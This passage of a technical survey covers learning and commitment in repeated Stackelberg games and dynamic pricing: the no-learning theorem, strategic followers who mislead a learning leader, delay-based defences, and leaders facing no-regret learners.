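In the best-known case, no policy does. A seller offers a fresh copy of the same item in every round. The buyer's value for it is 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability, and never changes. In a single round, a price of 8 always sells and earns 8. A price of 35 sells two times in three and earns 23 1/3 on average. A price of 96 sells one time in three and earns 32 on average, so 96 is the best price.

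If the seller charges 96 in every round, a buyer who refuses has value 8 or 35 and will never buy. But if she promised to cut the price to 35 after a refusal, a buyer with value 96 would refuse once and then gain 61 in every later round. A more elaborate search can do even worse. Suppose there are two rounds, and she charges 35 in the first, then 96 if he buys or 8 if he refuses. A buyer with value 96 gets 61 by buying at once and 88 by waiting, and a buyer with value 35 gets nothing by buying at once and 27 by waiting. Every buyer therefore waits, and she earns 8 over the two rounds.

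The no-learning theorem extends this to every policy: none earns more per round than the best fixed price. To prove it, take any policy. Let $Q(v)$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with value $v$ buys, and $P(v)$ his average payment per round, counting zero when he does not buy. He could have copied the purchases of a buyer with any other value $w$, or refused every time, so

$$vQ(v)-P(v)\ \ge\ vQ(w)-P(w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad vQ(v)-P(v)\ \ge\ 0.$$

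These are the conditions for a truthful one-round mechanism. The seller asks the buyer for his value, draws one of the $T$ rounds at random, and gives him the outcome the policy would have given a buyer with that value in that round. Telling the truth is best for him, and her expected revenue equals the policy's average revenue per round.

It remains to show that no honest one-round mechanism beats a fixed price. Number the values $v_1<\dots<v_K$, write $Q_k$ and $P_k$ for $Q(v_k)$ and $P(v_k)$, let $s_k$ be the probability that the value is at least $v_k$, and set $Q_0=P_0=0$. The conditions above give $P_k-P_{k-1}\le v_k(Q_k-Q_{k-1})$. Adding the honesty conditions for two neighbouring values shows that $Q_k\ge Q_{k-1}$. The seller's expected revenue is then

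$$\sum_k \mu_kP_k=\sum_k s_k(P_k-P_{k-1})\ \le\ \sum_k s_kv_k\,(Q_k-Q_{k-1}).$$

The revenue from a fixed price of $v_k$ is $s_kv_k$, and the differences $Q_k-Q_{k-1}$ are never negative and add up to at most 1. Revenue therefore cannot exceed the largest $s_kv_k$. In the example, it is at most a weighted average of 8, 23 1/3 and 32.

Other policies can tie with the fixed price. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, describe a "big deal" in which the buyer pays for every round in advance or gets nothing. Over ten rounds of the example, the seller would ask for 960 in round 1 and give the other nine copies away. Vanunts and Drutsa also extend the theorem to a buyer and seller who discount the future equally, but the theorem fails if one is less patient than the other.

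The theorem has a long history in the economics of regulation. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, studied a regulator who commits to a pricing policy for a firm whose costs only the firm can see. The costs may change over time, and the best policy depends on how much the firm's information in one period bears on later ones. If the costs never change, the regulator does best to repeat the best one-period policy. Albert and colleagues note that the pricing theorem also follows from a general theory of dynamic mechanisms that Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka published in 2014. The theorem requires a constant type. Marco Battaglini showed in 2005 that a firm's best contract with a long-term customer is not static when the customer's tastes change.

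### What the averaging argument assumes

Nothing in the first half of the proof is special to prices. For any game and any policy, let $z^k_{ij}$ be the probability, averaged over the rounds, that the leader plays $i$ while type $k$ plays $j$. Type $k$ could have copied type $l$, so

$$\sum_{i,j}z^k_{ij}\,u^F_k(i,j)\ \ge\ \sum_{i,j}z^l_{ij}\,u^F_k(i,j).$$

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) uses this to give a short proof for almost any repeated mechanism with fixed types, and credits the idea to Baron and Besanko. In the proof, a one-round designer asks for the types, draws a round at random, and imposes the outcome that repeated play would have produced in that round.

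A Stackelberg leader cannot dictate the follower's action. In a one-round game, he plays a best response to her commitment. In round 3 of 10, he may choose an action that is worse for him in that round because she has promised to make it up to him later. Repetition can therefore produce outcomes that no one-round commitment could. Pricing is an exception because the best mechanism a seller could impose is a fixed price, which buyers accept or refuse voluntarily.

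### Two games where the history helps

The theorem no longer holds after a small change to the pricing game. Albert and colleagues keep the values 8, 35 and 96 but allow only the prices 22, 40 and 61. The buyer sees the seller's probabilities but not the price she draws, so a mixture of prices works like its average, and the seller can in effect charge anything from 22 to 61. Her best one-round choice is to charge 22 with probability two thirds and 61 with probability one third, which averages 35 and earns 23 1/3.

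Over two rounds, the seller does better by charging 61 first. If the buyer accepts, she charges 61 again, and if he refuses, she charges 35. A buyer with value 96 gets 35 + 35 = 70 by accepting twice, and only 61 by waiting for the lower price. A buyer with value 35 refuses, then buys at 35 and breaks even, while accepting at 61 would cost him 26. A buyer with value 8 never buys. The seller earns 122, 35 and 0 from these three buyers respectively, which averages 26 1/6 a round.

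No menu could separate the buyers in this way in one round. Suppose she offered anyone who reported a value of 35 an even chance of the price 35 or the price 61. A buyer with value 96 would also report 35, since that gives him an average surplus of 48, while a sure price of 61 gives him only 35. In the repeated game, he has to go without the item in round 1 to get the discount.

With more rounds, she can make the wait longer. Over seven rounds, she can charge 61 for the first three, then offer 35 for the last four to a buyer who refused all three times and keep charging everyone else 61. A buyer with value 96 gets 245 by buying in every round and 244 by waiting, so he buys, and she earns 27 a round. This is less than the 32 a round she would earn if she could charge 96, because the theorem limits every pricing policy, including those with only a few prices.

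In the equilibrium section's running game, the leader gains in a different way. Her best one-round commitment is to play row 1 with probability one third, which earns her 5 1/6. Over two rounds, Albert and colleagues' optimal policy is to start with row 2. She then plays row 2 again if the follower went left, and each row with probability one half if he went right.

| | Follower's total if he starts left | Follower's total if he starts right | Leader's total from his choice |
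|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 0** | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| **Type 1** | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 |

Type 0 starts left. Type 1 is indifferent, so he starts right under the tie-breaking rule. A probability of 0.51 on row 1 in the second round would make him strictly prefer starting right. The leader earns 10.75 in total on average, or 5.375 a round.

The leader does not gain here from learning more about the follower. Once he has gone right, she knows that he is type 1, yet she plays a strategy that earns 4.5 against him when she could get 5 1/3. She has to accept this loss to earn 7 in round 1. Even a leader who knew his type from the start could earn no more than 5 3/8 over the two rounds.

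In a longer game, the leader can gain without learning the follower's type until the last round. Suppose she repeats the cycle row 2, row 1, row 1 and expects the follower to answer right, left, left. If he ever departs from this, she plays row 2 for the rest of the game. Type 0 gets 12 from each cycle, the same as he would get from departing, and type 1 gets 13. Both types follow the cycle, except that type 1 plays right in the last round. Over 30 rounds, the leader earns about 5.62 a round.

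Albert and colleagues reserve the term "effective learning" for policies that end up treating two types differently and earn more than the repeated one-round commitment. They acknowledge that their simulations cannot separate the effects of learning from those of commitment.

### A group that no one else resembles

To isolate learning, Albert and colleagues look for games where the leader can gain just by using what she finds out. Let $x^*$ be her best one-round commitment. Their condition requires a group of types, leaving out at least one type, such that

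- no best response to $x^*$ by a member is also a best response by an outsider;
- against this group alone, some other commitment $\hat x$ earns her more than $x^*$.

She then plays $x^*$ in every round but the last. In the last round, she plays $\hat x$ if the follower has acted like a member, and $x^*$ if he has not. She loses nothing in the earlier rounds and gains in the last one whenever the follower belongs to the group.

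The follower will cooperate if he loses enough by pretending. Let $g$ be the smallest amount that any type loses in one round of $x^*$ by playing an action from the other side. An outsider who imitates the group for $T-1$ rounds loses at least $(T-1)g$. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, he can gain at most 1 in the last round, so he will not imitate the group when $(T-1)g > 1$.

Members of the group may also have a reason to mislead the leader, because $\hat x$ may be worse for them than $x^*$. In Albert and colleagues' proof, she plays $\hat x$ only if every earlier action fits the group, so a member could avoid it by deviating once, which may lose him as little as $g$. The proof works if she instead plays $\hat x$ when a majority of the earlier actions fit the group. A member then has to play against his interest in at least half of those rounds to avoid $\hat x$, and an outsider in more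 than half to get it, so neither will do so if $T-1\ge 2/g$. With $g=0.05$, 41 rounds are enough.

Saving the change for the last round keeps the follower honest but makes the guaranteed gain small. If $\hat x$ adds 0.1 to the leader's expected payoff in the last of 41 rounds, she gains about 0.002 a round on average. The theorem shows that a fixed commitment is not optimal in such games, and the optimal policy may gain much more.

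Neither of the two games above meets the condition. At the best one-round commitment in the running game, type 1 is indifferent between left and right, and he plays left, as type 0 does. In the pricing game, a buyer with value 35 is indifferent at a price of 35. The condition is sufficient for learning to help, but these games show that it is not necessary.

### How common such games are

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an anomaly and that learning helps in most games. They draw the payoffs of each follower type independently from one distribution. Every follower action must have a counterpart such that the differences between their payoffs are jointly symmetric about zero, which rules out actions that are good for every type. The leader must have no action that is always at least as good as her others, since she would then have no use for information. With the numbers of actions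 fixed, they conclude that the probability that a game fails their condition falls at least as fast as $1/K$.

The argument for this has a gap. Their main theorem makes it unlikely that, at any commitment, all types share a best response, but the condition also requires that the types can be divided into two groups with no best response in common. Suppose that one type goes left, another goes right, and a third is indifferent. No action is common to all three, but the third type shares an action with each of the others, so no such division exists. With two follower actions, the condition fails whenever the best one-round commitment leaves any type indifferent, as in the running game. With more actions, several indifferent types can together rule out every such division.

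The simulations give better support, at least for games with many follower actions. Albert and colleagues drew 100 games for each combination of sizes, with every payoff uniform between 0 and 1, and counted how many met the condition. With five leader actions, the counts were as follows.

| Follower types | 5 follower actions | 10 follower actions | 15 follower actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 56 | 73 |
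| 3 | 53 | 85 | 91 |
| 4 | 65 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 71 | 94 | 98 |

Learning may also help in games that fail the condition, so the true shares are at least this high. The results are weaker when the leader has many actions and the follower has few. With 15 leader actions and 5 follower actions, the count rises only from 40 to 60 as the number of types goes from two to five.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether real games resemble random ones. Buyers differ only in their value, and all get the same payoff from refusing. Many economic models of regulation, auctions and insurance order types in a similar way, and randomly drawn payoffs almost never produce such an ordering. Attackers who rank targets in unrelated ways are closer to the random case.

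Beating a fixed commitment is also a lower standard than earning the Stackelberg payoff against each type. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) ask whether players who are uncertain about the game can reach that payoff just by playing each other. According to Albert and colleagues, they cannot always do so.

### Repetition compared with asking

A leader who can talk to the follower could offer him a randomised menu, as described in the equilibrium section, and repeat it every round. Albert and colleagues proved that a dynamic policy without communication earns almost as much as this in a long game. The follower first signals his type through his actions. With 5 actions and 25 types, two rounds are enough to give each type its own sequence of actions. The leader then plays the strategies that the menu lists for that type, each for a share of the remaining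 rounds that matches its probability.

The follower could be tempted to send the wrong code because sending the right one may mean playing bad actions for a few rounds, and because the shares cannot match the menu's probabilities exactly. The leader therefore mixes in a little of a second menu under which every type prefers honesty by at least $\delta > 0$. If such a menu exists, her payoff per round is lower than the best menu's by at most the order of $\sqrt{\log K/(T\delta^2)}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

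Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that the leader earns 1 when she matches the follower's action and 0 otherwise. There are two equally likely types, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, and neither cares what she does. A menu earns her 1 in every round. Without communication she has to guess in round 1, so her expected total payoff is half a unit lower.

A dynamic policy can also do much better than a menu. In the matching game from the equilibrium section, each type prefers the row meant for the other, so no menu earns the leader more than one half a round. Suppose instead that she starts with row 1, then plays row 1 whenever the follower has just gone left and row 2 whenever he has just gone right. The left type gets 0.5 a round by going left. If he goes right once, he loses 0.5 in that round and gains 0.5 in the next, so he is no better off. The right type faces the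 same trade after the first round. The leader fails to match only in the first round, when the follower is the right type, so she earns $T-1/2$ in total, compared with $T/2$ from a menu.

The follower loses nothing by lying to a menu, but to lie here he has to play an action that gives him a payoff of 0. The exact rule still matters, because the policy that Albert and colleagues print plays row 2 for good once the follower has gone right. Over more than two rounds, the left type would then go right in round 1 and collect 1 in every later round.

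### Computing a dynamic policy

A policy specifies a strategy for every history, so its size grows very fast with the number of rounds. With 5 follower actions, a policy contains 781 strategies for 5 rounds and more than 2.4 million for 10. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a single round, where it is the ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg problem.

Albert and colleagues extend the method of DOBSS to whole sequences of actions. Let $y^k_{t,j}$ be 1 if type $k$ plays $j$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a_k$ be his highest total payoff. For every type and every sequence $j_1,\dots,j_T$, they require

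$$0\ \le\ a_k-\sum_{t}u^F_k\big(x(j_1,\dots,j_{t-1}),j_t\big)\ \le\ M\Big(T-\sum_t y^k_{t,j_t}\Big).$$

The constant $M$ works as it does in DOBSS, except that it now singles out a whole sequence of actions instead of one action.

The leader's payoff multiplies her probabilities by all the $y$'s along a history. The program replaces each product with a variable that can be at most her probability, and at most 1 if the type's sequence passes through that history or 0 if it does not. Her payoffs are not negative, so the maximisation raises each variable to the value of the product it replaces. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with $nTK$ integer variables and on the order of $TKmn^T$ continuous ones.

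Two shortcuts limit what the leader remembers. The "Markovian" policy depends only on the round and the follower's last action. The "First-$k$" policy depends on the follower's first $k$ actions and stays constant after that, so the program does not grow with $T$ once the game is longer than $k+1$ rounds. Albert and colleagues tested both on random games with three leader actions, three follower actions and three types, using $k=3$ for the First-$k$ policy. The table gives the leader's average payoff per round, with running times in seconds in brackets.

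| Rounds | Optimal policy | First three rounds | Last action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.66 (0.02) |
| 2 | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.73 (0.48) |
| 3 | 0.76 (6.6) | 0.76 (6.5) | 0.75 (2.4) |
| 4 | 0.78 (79) | 0.78 (79) | 0.76 (11) |
| 5 | 0.79 (1,247) | 0.78 (104) | 0.76 (75) |
| 7 | unfinished after 3 hours | 0.78 (141) | 0.77 (6,657) |

The best randomised menu earned 0.72 in these games, and the leader earned more than that with a single repetition. In games of up to four rounds, a policy that remembers the first three is optimal, because the leader has no other rounds to remember when it makes its last move. Only the five-round games test the shortcut of remembering just the first three rounds. There it earned 0.01 less than the exact program and took a twelfth of the time. In larger games, with 10 leader actions, 5 follower actions and two types, the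 exact program did not finish for five rounds, so the shortcut's loss is unknown.

The gain from playing more rounds varies widely between games. In a version of chicken, two players want the same resource and do badly if both try to use it. One of the two follower types always tries to use it. The leader's average payoff per round rose from 1/6 in one round to 0.5 in two and 0.61 in five, while a menu earned her no more than 1/6. In a security game with one guard and two targets, her average rose only from 0.5 to 0.59 over five rounds. For an ordinary pricing game with values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the program found an average of exactly 0.4 for every length up to ten rounds, as the no-learning theorem predicts.

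### A leader who plans for the worst case

Balseiro, Kim and Russo (2021), in *On the Futility of Dynamics in Robust Mechanism Design*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. In their model, a principal commits to a dynamic mechanism, and an agent with private information best-responds over the whole horizon. For a broad class of games, the principal can do no better than repeat the best one-round mechanism. The class includes repeated sales of one or several goods, relationships with hidden information, and the allocation of a resource without money. They also construct games outside this class where a dynamic mechanism does strictly better.

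In their model, the agent's private information changes each round, following a distribution that he knows and the principal does not. The principal wants to limit the worst possible shortfall from what she would have earned had she known that distribution. Albert and colleagues think this objective explains the difference, since their own leader has a prior and maximises her average payoff. Zeng and Cao (2025), in *Dynamic Mechanism Collapse*, likewise attribute the result to worst-case reasoning with independent rounds.

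The objective matters when the information is new each time. Suppose a buyer's value tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he does not know it yet. A seller who knows this distribution can sell him tomorrow's item today for 1/2, but would earn only 1/4 on average by waiting and posting the best price. If she does not know the distribution, she cannot tell what to charge in advance.

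When the type never changes, the objective cannot be the whole explanation. Devanur and colleagues' argument covers a designer who maximises an expected payoff, and the optimum is still static if she can impose the outcome. Balseiro and colleagues' principal chooses the outcomes after hearing the agent's reports. Albert and colleagues' leader, by contrast, cannot impose the follower's action, and in the running game all of her gain comes from using later rounds to influence it.

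## Followers who mislead a learning leader

Methods for learning from myopic followers assume that each response is the follower's best response in that round, so a follower who looks ahead and knows how the leader learns can mislead her. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a seller who sets her prices with a standard no-regret algorithm. Suppose the buyer values the item at 1 but refuses every price above 0.05. Higher prices then earn nothing, so the algorithm settles at about 0.05.

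By the usual measure the seller did well, because 0.05 was the best fixed price given the refusals she saw. But if she had charged 0.99 in every round, the buyer would have had no reason to refuse. Amin and colleagues therefore compare her revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, and call the difference strategic regret. Later work on deception uses similar measures.

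### Imitating another type

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study a follower who behaves throughout as another type would. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher has two equally likely types, because black-market prices change over the year.

| | Ranger, attack on 1 | Ranger, attack on 2 | Type A, attacks 1 | Type A, attacks 2 | Type B, attacks 1 | Type B, attacks 2 |
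|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patrol 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |
| **Patrol 2** | −1 | 0.99 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. The poacher is then indifferent between the two areas and attacks area 1, which gives her 0.5. Against a known type B, she should patrol each area half the time, which gives her 0. If she could learn the type and the poacher were honest, she would average 0.25.

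A single test round reveals the follower's type only if he attacks the area he prefers in that round. If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability 3/5, type A prefers to attack area 1 and type B prefers area 2. If type A attacks area 2 instead, he gets −0.2 rather than 0.6 in that round, but she takes him for type B and switches to the half-half patrol. He then attacks area 1 and gets 1 in every later round, where honesty would have given him 0. One later round more than makes up for the 0.8 he lost in the test. The ranger now gets 0 from both types, no more than from her best single commitment without any learning.

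Gan and colleagues fix this by having her put slightly more weight on area 1 in the half-half patrol she uses for type B, so that he strictly prefers to attack area 2. This lowers her payoff from him only slightly, from 0 to −0.005. Type A can now pass for type B only by attacking area 2 too, which gives him −1/3 (Gan and colleagues print −1), so he prefers to be honest. Her average payoff is 0.2475.

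The remedy works only if a follower who lies about his type must then act like the type he claimed to be. The menus described earlier don't require this, so type A would claim to be type B and then attack area 1. In a long game, that attack would expose him and the ranger could go back to the 3/4 patrol, so the assumption seems reasonable. It is less reasonable near the end of the game.

In another game, a leader who ignores deception gets almost nothing, while one who plays the same row against every follower gets 0.5. But deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma where she commits first, an honest follower always defects, so she defects too and both get −2. If he convinces her that he prefers to answer cooperation with cooperation, and does so, she commits to cooperating and both get −1.

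### Waiting before acting on a response

Type A lies because he gives up 0.8 once and gains 1 in every round afterwards. An impatient follower values a payoff in the next round at $\gamma<1$ times the same payoff now. The discount can also stand for a probability of $1-\gamma$ that he leaves before the next round. In a long game, all rounds together are worth about as much to him as $T_\gamma=1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds now. With $\gamma=0.9$ this horizon is 10 rounds, and the gains from lying are worth about 9, far more than the 0.8 he gives up.

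If the ranger waits 24 rounds before using the answer in her patrols, the gains are worth $10\times 0.9^{24}\approx 0.798$ to type A, who is no longer better off lying.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader makes no use of an action for $D$ rounds, that action can change the follower's later payoffs by at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ in present value. He will therefore never give up more than this in the current round. To bring the limit down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to wait

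$$D=\big\lceil T_\gamma\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)\big\rceil$$

rounds, which is 70 rounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

While the leader waits to use the result of a commitment, she can run $D$ copies of her learning method in turn, so that each copy has its result by the time it needs it. This may multiply her regret by $D$, and it is usually better to test one commitment and then play the best one she knows of until she can use the result.

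Delay does not prevent small lies. Near the boundary of a best-response region, a wrong answer barely lowers the follower's payoff, so the learning method has to tolerate errors there. This is easy in pricing. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's fixed value lies in some interval, and she tests the midpoint as a price. If his answers were always honest, she could discard half the interval. Instead, she discards only a quarter, so the remaining interval still contains his value even if he lied, as long as the price was within a quarter of the interval's length of his value.

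Security games are harder because the ranger has to find a protection level for each of $n$ targets. Haghtalab and colleagues use the fact that her best commitment, once she removes protection from targets the attacker would not attack anyway, also minimizes a best-responding attacker's payoff. If he attacks target 3 at the current levels, target 3 gives him his highest payoff. The best commitment must hold him to that payoff or less, so it must protect target 3 at least as well as the current one does. Each attack therefore rules out lower protection levels for one target, and a small lie shifts the cutoff only slightly. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to $n$, compared with $n^3$ for the previous best method for myopic attackers.

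### How much impatience is enough

Amin and colleagues deter lies without an explicit delay. Their seller starts at a price of 1, never raises it, and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal (about 1% in a game of 10,000 rounds). A buyer with $\gamma=0.9$ gains so little from another 1% cut that he starts to buy when the price reaches about 92% of his value. A buyer who does not discount and has a value of 1 would refuse about 460 times and then pay about 0.01 for the rest of the game.

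When the buyer's value changes from round to round, the seller has to estimate how often he would accept each price, and the buyer can distort the estimate by lying many times. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that he can afford only a limited number of lies, because each one costs him the difference between the price and his value. If the seller draws 1,000 test prices evenly between 0 and 1, only about 20 of them are within 0.01 of a given value, so nearly all his lies cost more than 0.01.

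The bounds below omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Regret grows like | Source |
|---|---|---|
| one buyer, fixed value | $T_\gamma\sqrt T$ | Amin and colleagues |
| one buyer, fixed value | $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$ | Haghtalab and colleagues |
| one buyer, new value each round | $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$ | Haghtalab and colleagues |
| security game with $n$ targets | $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$ | Haghtalab and colleagues |

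*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) came between the first two results. It proves that sellers who only ever lower their prices cannot avoid regret of order $\sqrt T$, and gives a better algorithm that sometimes raises prices again.

Amin and colleagues proved that, for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on $T_\gamma$. The proof resembles that of the no-learning theorem but weights each round by the buyer's discount. If the buyer does not discount, $T_\gamma=T$ and the seller loses a constant amount per round however long she plays.

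The leader also has to know or guess how patient the follower is. Haghtalab and colleagues let her run several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Searches with long delays are reliable but those with short delays may be wrong, so she trusts a fast search only as far as it agrees with the slower ones. In security games and in pricing, this adds little more than a logarithmic factor to her regret.

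Whether followers are less patient than leaders depends on the market. Amin and colleagues have in mind online advertising, where an advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at his product and the opportunity soon loses its value. It is harder to see why a poacher would be less patient than a ranger.

### A limited budget for lies

A patient follower may still be limited in how far he can depart from his best response. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study this in a game where both players choose numbers and the follower's type $\zeta$ is also a number. The leader announces how her action will depend on his and on her current estimate of his type, $z_t$. She sees his actions with random noise, and he knows how she computes the estimate. For one choice of payoffs, his cost in round $t$ is a constant plus

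$$\tfrac{13}{9}\,m_t^2+\tfrac{1}{13}\,(z_t-3\zeta)^2,$$

where $m_t$ is the distance between his action and his best response. A follower of type 1 would thus like her to believe that he is type 3. The manipulation budget $C$ limits the expected total of the first term over the whole game.

Güçlü and colleagues show that the leader's regret is of order $\max\{\log T,\min\{C,T\}\}$, where $C$ is the follower's budget. With no budget, her regret is only of order $\log T$, because noise leaves her estimate with a squared error of about $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. Once the budget exceeds $\log T$, her regret grows in proportion to it. When the budget reaches the order of $T$, she loses a constant amount per round. She can achieve this rate without knowing $C$ by averaging the follower's past actions, after correcting for the effect of her own estimates.

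The proof that she cannot do better relies on one type imitating another. If her rule learned every type accurately, a type-1 follower could add about 0.046 to each of his actions and look exactly like type 1.1. He would lose 0.003 a round by doing this, but her estimate would move to 1.1, and he would gain 0.03 a round from that. A lie of size $\delta$ loses him an amount proportional to $\delta^2$ and gains him an amount proportional to $\delta$, so small lies always benefit him. His budget allows him a lie of about $\sqrt{C/T}$ in every round. When two types are this close together, she therefore cannot be accurate for both, and she loses about $C/T$ a round, or $C$ in total, against one of them.

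A small budget for the follower can help the leader if her learning rule is bad. In an example with the payoffs above, she forgets a scaling factor, so her estimate averages 0.46 when the true type is 1. The follower wants her to believe the type is 3 and pushes the estimate up, which at first brings it nearer to the truth. A budget of 0.0003 per round lowers her regret per round from 0.1461 to 0.1457, or about 0.3%, but a budget of 0.01 raises it to 0.1546. She would gain far more by correcting the rule.

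### Followers who learn too

Some followers choose their actions by their own learning rule instead of planning ahead, so they cannot mislead the leader on purpose. Such a follower adjusts to what his actions would have earned against the leader's past play and does not need to see her commitment, and she may be able to mislead him.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that the leader can get as close as she likes to the Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret follower, provided that none of his actions is redundant. She plays one fixed strategy, with a small margin so that he strictly prefers the response she wants. In the first two-by-two game, she plays row 1 with probability 0.49, and he loses 0.02 each time he goes left. If his regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, he goes left in at most 50,000 of them, and she averages at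 least 3.39. With more rounds she can reduce the margin and approach 3.5.

She can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg payoff. Many common learning algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues give a game like this one, in which the leader picks the row.

| | Leader, left | Leader, middle | Leader, right | Follower, left | Follower, middle | Follower, right |
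|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No commitment earns the leader more than 0. She does best when she plays row 2 and the follower plays right, but if she plays row 2 more than half the time, a best-responding follower plays the middle. Against a mean-based follower, she can average 0.99 over 10,000 rounds by playing row 1 for the first 5,000 and row 2 for the rest. He plays left in the first half, after which the columns' total payoffs to him are 50 for left, −5,000 for the middle and 0 for right. Once she switches, left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and right stays ahead of the middle until the end. He therefore plays right in the last 4,950 rounds, and she gets 2 in each.

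The follower has no regret in the usual sense, since no single action played throughout would have earned him more than his total of 0. Yet he would have gained 4,950 by going to the middle whenever he went right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss. For each action, it measures how much he would have gained by switching to one other action in every round where he played the original.

Deng and colleagues proved that if the follower's swap regret is low, the leader can beat the Stackelberg payoff by at most a vanishing amount per round. Each action he plays must then be close to a best response to her average strategy over the rounds in which he plays it, so she earns no more from those rounds than she could by committing to that average. If he has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret.

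According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022), the converse also holds. If a learning rule can suffer swap regret $R$, there is a game in which the leader earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg payoff, in total over all rounds. In this game, the leader's payoff is half of what the follower would gain from the swap that he fails to make. A best-responding follower has nothing to gain from a swap, so no commitment earns the leader more than 0 against him, but she earns $R/2$ against the learner.

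The guarantee for the leader does not extend to several learning followers who affect each other's payoffs. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two such followers in which the leader gets less than the Stackelberg payoff.

### Learning followers with hidden types

Mansour and colleagues also study games where the follower's type is drawn at random each round. If the follower has no regret for any type, the leader can still secure her Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium payoff, but preventing her from earning more is harder than when the follower has only one type.

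The follower can run a separate algorithm with low swap regret for each type. This limits what the leader earns from each type to what she could earn if she knew she faced that type, but that limit can be much higher than what a single commitment earns against all types together. Types 1 and 2 may go left in different rounds, so over time she can in effect play a different average strategy against each type.

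The follower can prevent this by treating each plan, which assigns one action to every type, as a single action and keeping his swap regret over plans low. When he randomises, several mixtures of plans can describe the same behaviour, so Mansour and colleagues use the mixture with the least regret. They called this measure polytope swap regret and proved that keeping it low limits the leader to her Bayesian Stackelberg payoff. They conjectured that no weaker condition would be enough.

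The protection comes with a large regret bound. With $V=n^K$ plans, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{TV\log V}$. For 5 actions and 10 types, that bound falls below $T$ only after about 157 million rounds.

### Followers who remember

A follower who neither learns from his own payoffs nor tries to mislead the leader may still respond to what she did in the past. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) gives the example of a politician who makes promises to successive groups of voters. A sceptical voter judges her by her earlier promises as well as the one she makes to him. In the paper's model, each follower responds to a weighted average of the leader's current and past strategies.

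Such followers slow the leader's experiments and lower her payoff during them. Suppose that followers in the first two-by-two game best-respond to the average of the last ten strategies, and the leader has played row 1 for a long time. If she switches to row 2, the average weight on row 1 falls by only a tenth per round. The followers keep going left for four more rounds, and in each of these she gets 1 instead of the 3 she would get against a follower without memory.

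Hebbar and Langbort have the leader change her strategy slowly, so that the average the followers respond to stays close to her current strategy. If followers always played a best response, even a tiny difference between the two could change their action. Hebbar and Langbort therefore assume quantal responses, where a follower chooses better actions more often but not always, and his probabilities change smoothly with the leader's strategy. The leader knows the payoffs of every type and has type feedback. If followers remember $B$ rounds, her regret is of order $\sqrt{BT}$, so a memory of ten rounds roughly triples it compared with a memory of one. If followers give every past round equal weight, the bound grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing.

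## Leaders who cannot commit to future offers

A leader who follows a dynamic policy has committed in advance to how she will use what she learns, but many leaders can commit only for the current round. For example, a shop can honour today's price but can't easily promise to ignore a customer's purchase when it sets tomorrow's price. Such a leader will use whatever she has learned, and the follower expects this when he chooses his action. The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which her strategy in each round must be optimal given her beliefs at that point.

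### A sale in two rounds

A seller offers one buyer a fresh copy of an item in each of two rounds. His value for a copy is 1 or 3 with equal probability and never changes, and neither discounts the future. If she can commit, she charges 3 in both rounds and earns 1.5 a round on average, or 3 in total. By the no-learning theorem, no other policy earns her more.

Now suppose she sets each price when its round comes. Let $b$ be her probability, at the start of round 2, that his value is 3. A price of 3 earns her $3b$ and a price of 1 earns her 1, so she charges 3 if $b>1/3$ and 1 if $b<1/3$. The plan to charge 3 twice then fails. If a high-value buyer always bought in round 1, she would infer from a refusal that the value is 1 and cut the price to 1. He would do better to refuse and gain 2 in round 2.

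Let $p$ be the first price. The low-value buyer gains nothing in round 2, because the price is never below 1 then, so he buys in round 1 if $p<1$ and refuses if $p>1$. At $p=1$ he is indifferent. A high-value buyer who reveals himself by buying in round 1 pays 3 in round 2, so his total gain is $3-p$. If a refusal would make the seller charge 1 in round 2, he gains 2 by refusing. He therefore reveals himself for certain only if $3-p\ge 2$, that is, $p\le 1$.

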